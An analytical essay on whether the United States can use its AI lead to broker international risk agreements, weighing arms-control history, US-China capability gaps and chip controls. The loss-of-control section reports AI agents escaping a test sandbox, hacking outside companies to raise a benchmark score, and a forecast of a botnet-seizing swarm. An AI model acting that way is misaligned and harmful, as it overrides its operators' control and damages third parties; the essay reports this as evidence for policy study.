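# One leading state and international agreements on AI risk, judged by the record of arms control

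## What the proposals ask one leading state to do

Since 2023, a number of scholars and technology executives have proposed that a single state use its lead in artificial intelligence (AI) to build a worldwide agreement on the technology's gravest risks. That state is usually the United States, home to the companies with the most capable systems. Most of the proposals take the international control of nuclear technology as their model. In his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower offered to spread the civilian uses of nuclear technology under international supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. American pressure and technology helped bring about each of these steps, and most states came to accept limits on nuclear technology.

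Can one state with a lead in AI bring the rest of the world into an agreement on the risks of AI? A leading state is the one with the most advanced form of a technology and the most influence over who else can get it. A risk-reduction agreement is any understanding between states, binding or not, that aims to make a shared danger less likely or less severe.

### Risks that cross borders

The proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They focus mainly on dangers that can start in one country and cause harm in another.

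Misuse is the most familiar of these dangers. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) singles out biology. A future system might help a malicious group plan a pathogen and make up for its lack of laboratory skill by answering questions when the work goes wrong. Tests by the RAND Corporation had by then found that language models gave would-be attackers little beyond what the open internet already offered, but those results are more than two years old and concern much weaker systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, counts cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the serious risks. A strict domestic law gives limited protection against either, since an attacker can use a model from a country with laxer laws.

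Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop in time. In a limited case in July 2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps on their own) escaped a locked test environment at OpenAI, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could seize the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, which he presents as a worry rather than a calculation. The incident is better evidence for the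 narrower point that a failure inside one company can affect others who had no say in its precautions.

The case that military use of AI could cause accidents rests more on plausibility than on evidence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments settle which decisions must stay with people. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI.) Liao also said that concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or widen a war are still lacking.

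These dangers require different agreements. Misuse becomes more likely as capable systems spread, so slowing the spread helps. Loss of control is most likely where systems are most advanced, which is in the leading state, so an agreement that restricts only other countries would not address it. To reduce the risk of military accidents, rivals need to talk to each other, whatever either does about other countries.

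### Arms control, nonproliferation and technology sharing

Arms control means agreed limits on making, holding, testing or using weapons, and it binds the states that have them. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, cites the New START treaty, in which the United States and Russia agreed to limit their strategic missile launchers. Nonproliferation aims to stop a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups, and it can leave existing holders' stocks untouched. Technology sharing gives others equipment, knowledge or access. It is usually called benefit-sharing when a state shares in return for the recipient accepting limits.

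One agreement can contain all of these. Under the NPT, most members gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons, the members that already had them promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and all members kept a claim to peaceful nuclear technology. The parts support each other, so a member that feels cheated on one has a reason to neglect the others.

Confidence-building measures are a weaker instrument, in which rivals voluntarily show each other more of what they are doing and open lines of communication. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* classifies the AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 as measures of this kind. Neither restrains what the two countries build, and neither includes verification, which is how parties check whether the others are keeping an agreement.

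Some analysts think it is misleading to discuss AI in the language of arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group on strategy and defence, describes treating AI as a class of weapons that negotiators can count and cap as a category error. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the computing power, chip factories, talent and energy that go into it. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also finds traditional arms control ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across most kinds of mental work. It suggests new models, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

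The objection is strong against any treaty that would limit how many AI systems a country may have, as treaties have limited missiles. It is weaker against schemes that control inputs, since governments can count, license and withhold chips and the machines that make them. The main proposals for a leading state rely on safety standards, control of inputs, access to technology, or limits on the speed of development, and none would cap the number of AI systems.

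### What a leader supplies

The political scientist Oran Young distinguished three forms of leadership in a 1991 article, *Political Leadership and Regime Formation*. A state may be good at one and poor at another.

Structural leaders turn power and resources into bargaining leverage by promising or withholding something others need. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, is a current example. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, among them Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration under it to protect sensitive technology and stop theft and smuggling, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported.

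In Young's terms, entrepreneurial leaders are brokers who frame the issues, look for deals that the parties have overlooked and bring them together. The United Kingdom played this role in 2023 when it convened the first AI Safety Summit, although it controls far less of the chip supply chain than the United States.

Intellectual leaders supply ideas that change how the parties understand their problem, and they may have no power. During the Second World War, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy. He did not persuade them, but a similar idea reappeared in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American blueprint for an international authority over nuclear materials. Some eighty years later, Hatz (2025) found in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that scholars were reviving the report for AI.

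Young was writing mainly about individuals, and he expected successful negotiations to need more than one form of leadership. The usual case for American leadership in AI, however, rests heavily on the structural kind. O'Keefe, for example, points to American companies, cloud providers and alliances. A state can have all of these and still lack a broker whom its rivals trust.

The best-known argument for having a single leader comes from the economic historian Charles Kindleberger. In *The World in Depression* (1973) he argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and lasted so long because Britain was no longer able to stabilise the world economy and the United States was not yet willing to. Nobody kept a market open for goods that other countries could not sell, kept lending abroad when times were bad, or supplied cash in a banking panic. The political scientist Robert Keohane gave the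 name "theory of hegemonic stability" to the wider claim that the world economy stays open and orderly when one dominant state bears the cost of keeping it so. In *After Hegemony* (1984) he agreed that a dominant state makes it easier to set up common rules, but argued that the rules can outlive the dominance, because institutions give their members information about one another and make further deals easier to reach.

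The reasoning relies on the idea of public goods, which are benefits that nobody can be excluded from, even if they didn't help pay. A lower chance of an engineered pandemic is one example. Every state prefers that others pay, so there is a danger that none will. Suppose the necessary precautions cost 100 units. If the leading state expects to gain 120 from them, it will pay the full cost, since it still comes out 20 ahead, and every other state will benefit without paying. If it expects to gain only 50, it will not act alone.

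On a strict reading of the theory, the good then goes unsupplied. Duncan Snidal, in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), argued that a small group of states could still supply it. If two other states expect gains of 35 and 30, the three together gain 115, more than the cost of 100. If they pay 45, 30 and 25, each comes out 5 ahead. No member can profitably leave, because the remaining two would gain at most 85 and would give up the project. (The numbers are only an illustration, and real governments also have to agree on who pays what.) More generally, a group of *k* states can supply a good of cost *C* if their gains satisfy *b*₁ + … + *b*ₖ > *C*, but the sum would fall below *C* if any one member left. Cooperation can therefore even increase as a dominant state declines, since the others can no longer count on it to pay for everything.

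Snidal also objected that the theory assumes the leader's services benefit everyone. A strong state can make others contribute to an order that mostly suits itself, and many of the goods it provides are not public. The objection applies to AI with some force, because lower risk is a public good but access to advanced chips and models is not. The supplier decides who gets them, and several of the proposals have the leader offer this access in return for other states' help in lowering the risk.

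The present leader may also be better described as a small group than as a single state. According to O'Keefe's figures, the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines those chips require. These figures are from 2024, but they suggest that American leadership would in practice need the consent of several other governments.

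### The proposals compared

Some authors want the leading state to found an institution. *Going Nuclear?*, a 2023 article by Backovsky and Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin, argues that the United States should lead on global AI governance without monopolising it. The article attributes the IAEA's success to American strategic leadership combined with a secretariat independent enough to contradict its most powerful member. Its example is from 2003, when the agency's director general contradicted the United States by telling the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

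Backovsky and Bryson contrast this with the Global Partnership on AI, a body of 29 states at the time, for which Bryson served as an expert. The first Trump administration insisted on a clause that kept the partnership from developing norms or policy. Its steering committee then read the clause so broadly that, for three years, the experts could not take up AI governance itself. Backovsky and Bryson therefore want a central agency with both political and technical capacity to be set up soon. The IAEA had thirteen years to gain expertise before it had to verify compliance with the NPT. As partners for Washington they suggest the European Union, which had moved faster on regulation, and possibly China. They say much more about how the agency should work than about what its members would have to give up.

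OpenAI suggested a looser version in May 2026. Hours before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, told reporters that OpenAI would support a global body led by the United States, with China as a member. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), Lehane compared it to the IAEA and said one way to build it would be to connect the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, with other countries' safety institutes. Such a network could start without a treaty, but it would have little power at first because testing offices can compare their findings without being able to make governments act on them.

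Other proposals centre on access to the technology, and *Chips for Peace* is the most fully worked out. In it, O'Keefe, who formerly worked at OpenAI, asks members to regulate frontier AI at home to a common standard, share its benefits with states that would otherwise go without, and act together to keep high-risk systems from nonmembers. The shared benefits would compensate states for regulating, and the restrictions would prevent nonmembers from undercutting those that do.

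Under the proposed regulation, governments would monitor the companies that use the most cloud computing, which should reveal who is developing frontier models. Developers would test these models for specific dangerous capabilities. Models without those capabilities would fall outside the agreement, and most models that had them could still be used with basic safeguards. An intergovernmental body would set the standards, and member states would write them into their own law. The body's inspectors, reviews by other members and the intelligence services of larger states would help find states that did not comply. A state that continued to break the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

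The benefits O'Keefe lists are subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. He wants the likely recipients, mostly in the Global South, to have the main say in what the package contains. He also notes that a recipient could accept chips or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), then leave the agreement and keep them, a problem he does not claim to have solved.

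Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a shorter version of the same exchange in the *Financial Times* on 1 July 2026. He called for a "US-led international forum" of government representatives and independent technical experts that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) noted that his models were aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA, and that enforcement remained the open question. Two weeks later, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) added a domestic condition, presenting a national standard in American law as the foundation for the international one.

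O'Keefe and Altman differ on who pays. O'Keefe would require the states that gain most from AI to contribute to the others. Altman promises availability to those who follow the rules, which would allow selling to them at the market price.

A third approach concerns the speed of AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those technical and political tools (text reproduced in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They did not ask for a slowdown now, as Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* while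 endorsing the request. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The signatories give Washington a modest role, closer to sponsoring research than to leading a club.

Amodei went further in September. Under his plan, each frontier company would first give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows. The steps need not come strictly in this order, and Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is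 more concrete about the international step. It proposes that the United States pursue coordination with China on AI safety without loosening export controls, the national rules that require a licence to send listed goods abroad.

| Proposal | Who leads | Who may join | What members give | What members get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backovsky and Bryson, 2023 | The United States, without a monopoly, through an independent agency | Broad membership; the EU and possibly China as partners | Acceptance of a central agency with political and technical powers | Technical help with responsible use; rules with wide legitimacy |
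| O'Keefe, July 2024 | The United States and its democratic allies | Most states willing to accept the terms; China's place left open | Regulation at home, shared benefits, joint restrictions on nonmembers | Access to chips and models, aid, protection from undercutting |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | The United States | Countries around the world, including China | Participation in common safety standards | Safer and more resilient systems |
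| Altman, July 2026 | The United States, through a forum | Nations and companies that follow the rules | Compliance with accepted standards | Access to the technology; impartial analysis of risks |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government, as sponsor | Not specified | Work on tools for coordination | The option to slow down together later |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Companies first, then democracies with the United States at their head | Democracies; authoritarian states as far as verification allows | Access for evaluators; limits on the pace of progress | Time for safety work without loss of commercial position |

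The proposals differ most on China's place. Lehane's May proposal included it as a member from the start, but his July text does not mention it and speaks of a global approach "built on democratic values". O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies, though he observes that the dangers are likely to transcend political systems. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants talks with Beijing but would deny it advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, replied that a government is unlikely to negotiate after being described as a grave danger. Apart from tone, the proposals face a real tradeoff. The more an agreement is meant to prevent loss of control, the less sense it makes without the second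 most advanced country, but an agreement that works by withholding chips has to exclude some country.

The proposals also differ in what they would require of the leading state. Backovsky and Bryson would have it accept an agency it does not control. O'Keefe would have it regulate its own industry and pay into a common fund, and Amodei wants outside evaluators in its companies. Altman is the least specific. The present US government has moved some way towards accepting evaluators. As Amodei notes in his November essay, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. The government is much less receptive to international rules, and Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

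Four of the six proposals come from frontier AI companies or their employees, who would be subject to the rules and in some cases would sell the technology offered as the reward. Their stake in the outcome does not make the proposals wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at any plan in which sharing the benefits of AI would be hard to distinguish from gaining customers for it.

Other proposals do not rely on one state to lead. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, beginning with a threshold for whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The LawAI commentary recommends that the United States and China set up and run the world's best AI laboratory together, so that neither gains an advantage over the other.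 Another proposal is for the two countries to stop all work on superintelligence.

### How much the nuclear record can prove

Many of these plans appeal to nuclear history, so their strength depends partly on what that history can show. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and found that the comparison can serve several purposes even if the two technologies are not much alike. It supplies concepts, such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", an adaptation of mutual assured destruction in which rivals hold back from racing to superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's attempt. The comparison also supplies warnings about what to avoid, and it makes radical ideas respectable, since governments once seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body.

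This is a fair defence of the analogy as an aid to thought, but it does not show that a policy that worked for uranium will work for chips. Hatz included only works that make recommendations for AI and engage closely with a nuclear case or theory, so the 43 works come largely from people who already thought the comparison worth making. She does report the critics' arguments, and she repeats several authors' warnings against overstating what a single history can show.

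A state has only once held sole possession of a technology this destructive and offered to place it under international control. That attempt, in the 1940s, failed, and nobody can tell from one case whether the offer or the circumstances of the Cold War were at fault. Even counting later agreements, history provides only a handful of agreements on dangerous technologies in which one state clearly led. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so several explanations will usually fit all of the cases.

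The cases people remember are a biased sample. The IAEA, one of the institutions that writers on AI most often propose as a model, survived. Backovsky and Bryson write that whenever the United States decided in the last century to support global governance strategically, this catalyzed largely effective regimes. But their article also describes the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union blocked. Anyone who starts from the surviving institutions will tend to conclude that leadership works, because they will overlook the attempts that produced none.

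In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) grant one important similarity between the technologies, which is that a nuclear explosion and a large AI model both require scarce physical inputs, but they argue that the differences outweigh the likenesses. A reactor can run on fuel that is useless for a bomb, so the United States has been able to conclude nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries to prevent proliferation. No comparable distinction separates a helpful AI system from a harmful one, and the model that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Reactors and centrifuges are hard to move unnoticed, whereas anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it. Private firms also dominate AI development, having built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two.

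Klyman and Piliero conclude that states should concentrate on limiting behaviour rather than the technology. They cite the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted how warships manoeuvred near each other but not the ships themselves. Backovsky and Bryson give this distinction less weight. Computation needs buildings, chips and a great deal of electricity, and they compare the protection this infrastructure needs with that of nuclear power plants. Both points can be right. Chips are physical and come from few suppliers, but unlike uranium they emit no radiation for inspectors to detect, and controlling them does little about a model already in circulation. O'Keefe concedes that his own analogy is limited because AI chips have a far wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Restricting chips would therefore disrupt ordinary business and research more.

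A precedent is most useful when it is clear which feature of the case produced the result. The nuclear energy arrangements worked partly because a state could have electricity without the means to make a bomb, so they are only limited evidence in favor of sharing AI models. The failure of 1946 is stronger evidence, because the United States had a complete monopoly on the bomb, a more dominant position than any country now holds in AI, and still could not bring its main rival into the agreement.

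## Judging whether the lead is large and long enough

A technological lead gives a state bargaining power in two ways. Other states may want what it has and accept conditions to get it, or they may fear falling further behind and agree to limits that also slow the leader. Both kinds of power weaken as rivals catch up. Suppose a government values access to a certain AI model at 10 units a month, and its own companies will match that model in eight months. An offer of access is then worth at most 80 units, and the government will refuse conditions that cost more. If its companies needed two years, the offer could be worth up to 240. (The numbers are invented.)

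Fear of being left behind is a less reliable source of power, because a frightened government may order a crash programme instead, as Stalin did two weeks after Hiroshima.

A leading state also has to know how long its advantage will last, and the American record on this is poor. In July 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb two months later.

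### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and the average appears to cover models only through the end of 2025.

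In 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of its nine tests used questions that it believed the models had not seen in training. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast from 80,000 Hours in late 2026, gave the lag as six and a half months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens export controls and cracks down on the copying of American models. Six to nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate for December 2026, though the upper end is a forecast.

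The uncertainty in measuring the lead is large compared with the lead. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, and three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the difference of 6.6 points corresponds to a little under six months.

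Some measures make the lead look much smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, had beaten the best American models at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) in tests by the evaluator Arena. In March, the best American and Chinese models had Arena ratings of 1,503 and 1,464. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported this as a gap of 2.7 percent. That figure seems to be the 39-point difference divided by the lower rating, which means little because the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. On the usual scale, a 39-point difference means that users prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. That is a narrow margin, but ordinary users' preferences are a poor guide to which model could plan a cyberattack.

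The American lead over Kimi K3 was clearer on dangerous capabilities. In joint tests by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*), and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. CAISI cautioned that its estimate of K3's cyber ability came from one benchmark of 41 tasks and was therefore less certain than its estimates for other models. The result also doesn't measure ability in biology or automated AI research, two of the areas an agreement would most need to cover.

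These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. American companies keep some of their most capable systems unreleased, and Chinese companies may do the same, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

For bargaining with third countries, the lag of open-weight models matters more than the lag of China as a whole. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without permission from Washington or Beijing. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 index points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The figures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps, so a follower may be many points behind a model that is only a few months old. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for cyber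 capabilities alone, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the best open-weight model. A government that dislikes the leader's terms can therefore wait about half a year for a free substitute.

The capability gap between two countries also depends on how fast capabilities are growing, not only on the lag in months. Cyber capabilities are doubling roughly every five months, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. At that rate, a follower six and a half months behind has about 40 percent of the leader's cyber capability (2^(−6.5/5) ≈ 0.41). If progress accelerates, the same lag will leave the follower with a smaller share.

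### Compute, chips and who controls them

The lead is much larger in compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. Fist and colleagues estimate that American companies can use about ten times as much compute as Chinese companies. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much as China. Fist and colleagues put the American advantage in producing compute at 50 to 100 times. Chinese companies narrow the gap in usable compute by buying, smuggling and renting American chips.

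Improvements in training methods shorten the lead that an advantage in compute provides. Fist and colleagues suggest that developers may get ten times more out of the same compute each year. If both countries benefit equally from such improvements, a follower with 1/*R* of the leader's compute can match the leader's present model after about log *R* / log *g* years, where *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency. If *g* is 10, the lag is one year when *R* is 10 and two years when *R* is 100. On this estimate, which leaves out talent, data and money, each further year of lead would require another tenfold advantage in compute.

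The measured lag is shorter than this sum predicts. One likely reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Fist and colleagues cite an industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from doing this would add about seven months to the American lead. They think better protection against distillation and theft, tighter chip controls and faster construction of data centres could together extend the lead from eight months to more than two years. By that estimate, stopping distillation would bring the lead to about 15 months. The other measures would have to add at least nine more, and Fist and colleagues expect only "several" from tighter chip controls.

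China's weakness in chipmaking looks more durable. China cannot yet make the most advanced lithography machines or large quantities of high-bandwidth memory. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis estimating that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. But these figures compare production plans, leave out other Chinese chipmakers, and stop at 2027.

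Electricity could work in China's favour over a longer period. China generates more than twice as much as the United States, where local opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of data centres. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that abundant power cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips. She is probably right about a slowdown of limited length, which is what she has in mind, but a negotiation lasting several years would give China more time to improve its chips and put the electricity to use.

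The US government does not own most of these advantages, whereas in 1945 it owned its atomic bombs and the factories that made them. Private companies with their own customers and shareholders own the best American models and the means of making advanced chips, and some of these companies, such as TSMC and ASML, are in allied countries. An American president who offers chips to a partner, or threatens to withhold them from a rival, is therefore bargaining partly with what those companies own.

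### How long agreements take

Past negotiations give a rough idea of how long a lead would have to last. The table shows the number of months from a first serious proposal to signature and to entry into force, when an agreement becomes binding. It includes the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons worldwide.

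| Agreement or lead | Counted from | Months to signature | Months to entry into force | Length of lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | 35 | 44 | |
| NPT | Ireland's proposal at the UN, October 1958 | 116 | 137 | |
| NPT, later starting point | First American draft, August 1965 | 34 | 55 | |
| INF Treaty | President Reagan's "zero option", November 1981 | 73 | 78 | |
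| Chemical Weapons Convention | American draft, April 1984 | 105 | 156 | |
| American nuclear monopoly | First American test, July 1945 | | | 49 |
| American lead in AI models | Estimates for late 2026 | | | 6 to 9 |

The time an agreement took depends heavily on the starting point chosen, as the two rows for the NPT show. The table also contains only successes, so it understates how long a leader should expect to wait. Even these agreements all took at least 34 months to reach signature. The US nuclear monopoly was just long enough to cover the negotiation of the IAEA Statute, up to its entry into force. When the United States presented the Baruch Plan in June 1946, it had 38 months of monopoly left.

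Suppose Washington proposes an AI treaty in December 2026, the talks take three years, and China stays eight months behind throughout. By August 2027, Chinese companies can build anything Washington had to offer at the start. When the treaty is signed in December 2029, they have what American companies had that April. If Washington offered the models it had at the start, the offer would therefore lose its value before the negotiators had made much progress. The United States would still be ahead at the end, but only if its companies had kept advancing, which is a problem if the treaty is meant to slow them down.

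Even a two-year gap, which Fist and colleagues consider possible, would be ten months shorter than the fastest route to signature in the table.

Control of chips could change the result, because a country needs new ones every year to train larger models and serve more users. A leader that supplies chips can offer or withhold them throughout the talks and after an agreement is signed, whatever happens to the gap between models. That would require China's chip industry to remain far behind until at least the end of 2029, and the forecasts for Huawei don't cover 2028 or 2029. The leader also loses this influence if it sells freely in the meantime, or if it withholds so much that the rival replaces it as a supplier.

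Less ambitious agreements take less time. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. Eight months is also roughly the current AI gap. But the agreement did not limit any weapons, and neither side needed a lead to get it.

### Whether to widen the lead first

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to widen their lead before they rely on it. It argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large. If rivals were close behind, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts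 in the meantime.

According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. If the gap were too large to close, Beijing might prefer a deal.

The plan may leave too little time to negotiate a treaty. Anthropic expects AI powerful enough to transform the economy and the military balance to exist by 2028. If serious negotiation began only once the larger lead was in place, a treaty that moved as fast as the IAEA Statute would be signed around 2031, about three years after the systems it was meant to govern had arrived. Anthropic sells models in competition with Chinese companies and would benefit commercially from the controls it recommends, so its estimates need independent support. Its argument for bargaining from a large lead is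 plausible, but Anthropic gives no historical case of a rival that made concessions because the other side had such a lead.

Qian objects that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. She put the question to people in Washington who wanted to get further ahead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. She argues that fear of China influences the debate more than measured capability does, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent reason not to regulate. A government could meet the objection by naming in advance the gap at which it would open talks, but it would then have to trust the measurements of that gap.

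Fist and colleagues want to widen the lead and prepare for an agreement at the same time. They consider even a two-year lead fragile, since a rival could erase it by stealing the weights of the best model. They want Washington to use the dialogue announced in September 2026 to work out common guidelines with China on managing the risks of automated AI research, and to discuss which verification methods the two countries might accept. This is the most convincing position on timing, because the preparation takes years and commits nobody to a treaty. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on verification technology for AI. Fist and colleagues pay less attention to how Beijing would respond if Washington invited it to cooperate while tightening chip controls.

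Others reject binding limits. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) accept that dialogue is wise but argue that authoritarian states would cheat on a treaty and use American restraint to catch up or move ahead. They also argue that governments would need deep access to each other's models and data to check compliance, and would be unlikely to grant it. The argument about access remains strong because no method of verifying AI agreements is mature.

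McBride and Thierer's claim that threatened states cheat is too general. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, subject to each other's inspections, although Washington later accused Russia of violating the treaty and withdrew in 2019. McBride and Thierer also wrote when the case for limits looked weaker. They thought AI was unlikely to create new weapons threats, but Anthropic has since built a model, Mythos Preview, that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks on its own. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies might slow down too, to the extent that they learn from American models and train on American chips. This might delay their overtaking the United States, but it would not prevent it.

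### Whether a state that is behind will agree to stay there

Any leader that negotiates from strength also faces the objection that a state far behind has little reason to sign an agreement that freezes it in that position. The nuclear record mostly supports this for states that expected to catch up. The Soviet Union rejected international control while only the United States had the bomb. China refused to join the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, a year before its first explosion, and stayed out of the NPT until 1992. By then it had long had an arsenal, and the treaty recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state. Many other countries did accept a permanent disadvantage under the NPT, but most of them were not close to having a bomb and received something in return. A large lead is therefore likely to help more in negotiations with third countries than with the main rival.

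The INF Treaty is the best case for building up strength first. The Soviet Union rejected Reagan's proposal in 1981, when it had modern intermediate-range missiles in the field and the United States was offering only to cancel a planned deployment. American missiles began to arrive in Europe in late 1983, the Soviet negotiators walked out, and four years later the two sides agreed to destroy the whole class. The American buildup helped, as did a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. But the United States had been closing a gap rather than widening a lead, and the treaty left neither side with any of these missiles.

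An AI agreement could also treat the parties equally, by setting a limit on capability that neither may exceed until both know how to control more capable systems. China would have more reason to sign, because it could catch up to that limit. The United States would have to let its lead shrink, which is what McBride and Thierer want to avoid. At present it would give up six to nine months of advantage. If Anthropic's plan succeeded, the United States would give up as much as two years, and an American government would probably find that concession harder to make.

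## Making the first offer

A leading state that wants an agreement usually has to make the first offer, because it holds what the others lack. The offer shows a rival how much the leader will give up, and when. The United States made such offers on battleships in 1921, atomic energy in 1946 and biological weapons in 1969. Britain and Japan accepted the offer on battleships within three months. The Soviet Union never accepted the offer on atomic energy. It signed the treaty on biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme.

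### Atomic energy, 1946

In the autumn of 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped that the American bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. It did not, and according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), this led him to accept a more cooperative approach. In January 1946 he set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to work out how international control could function. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer did most of the drafting.

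The result was the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Oppenheimer's group did not think inspection alone would be enough, since most of the steps toward a power station are also steps toward a bomb. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any government that ran such a plant itself would be in violation, so inspectors would not have to guess at its intentions.

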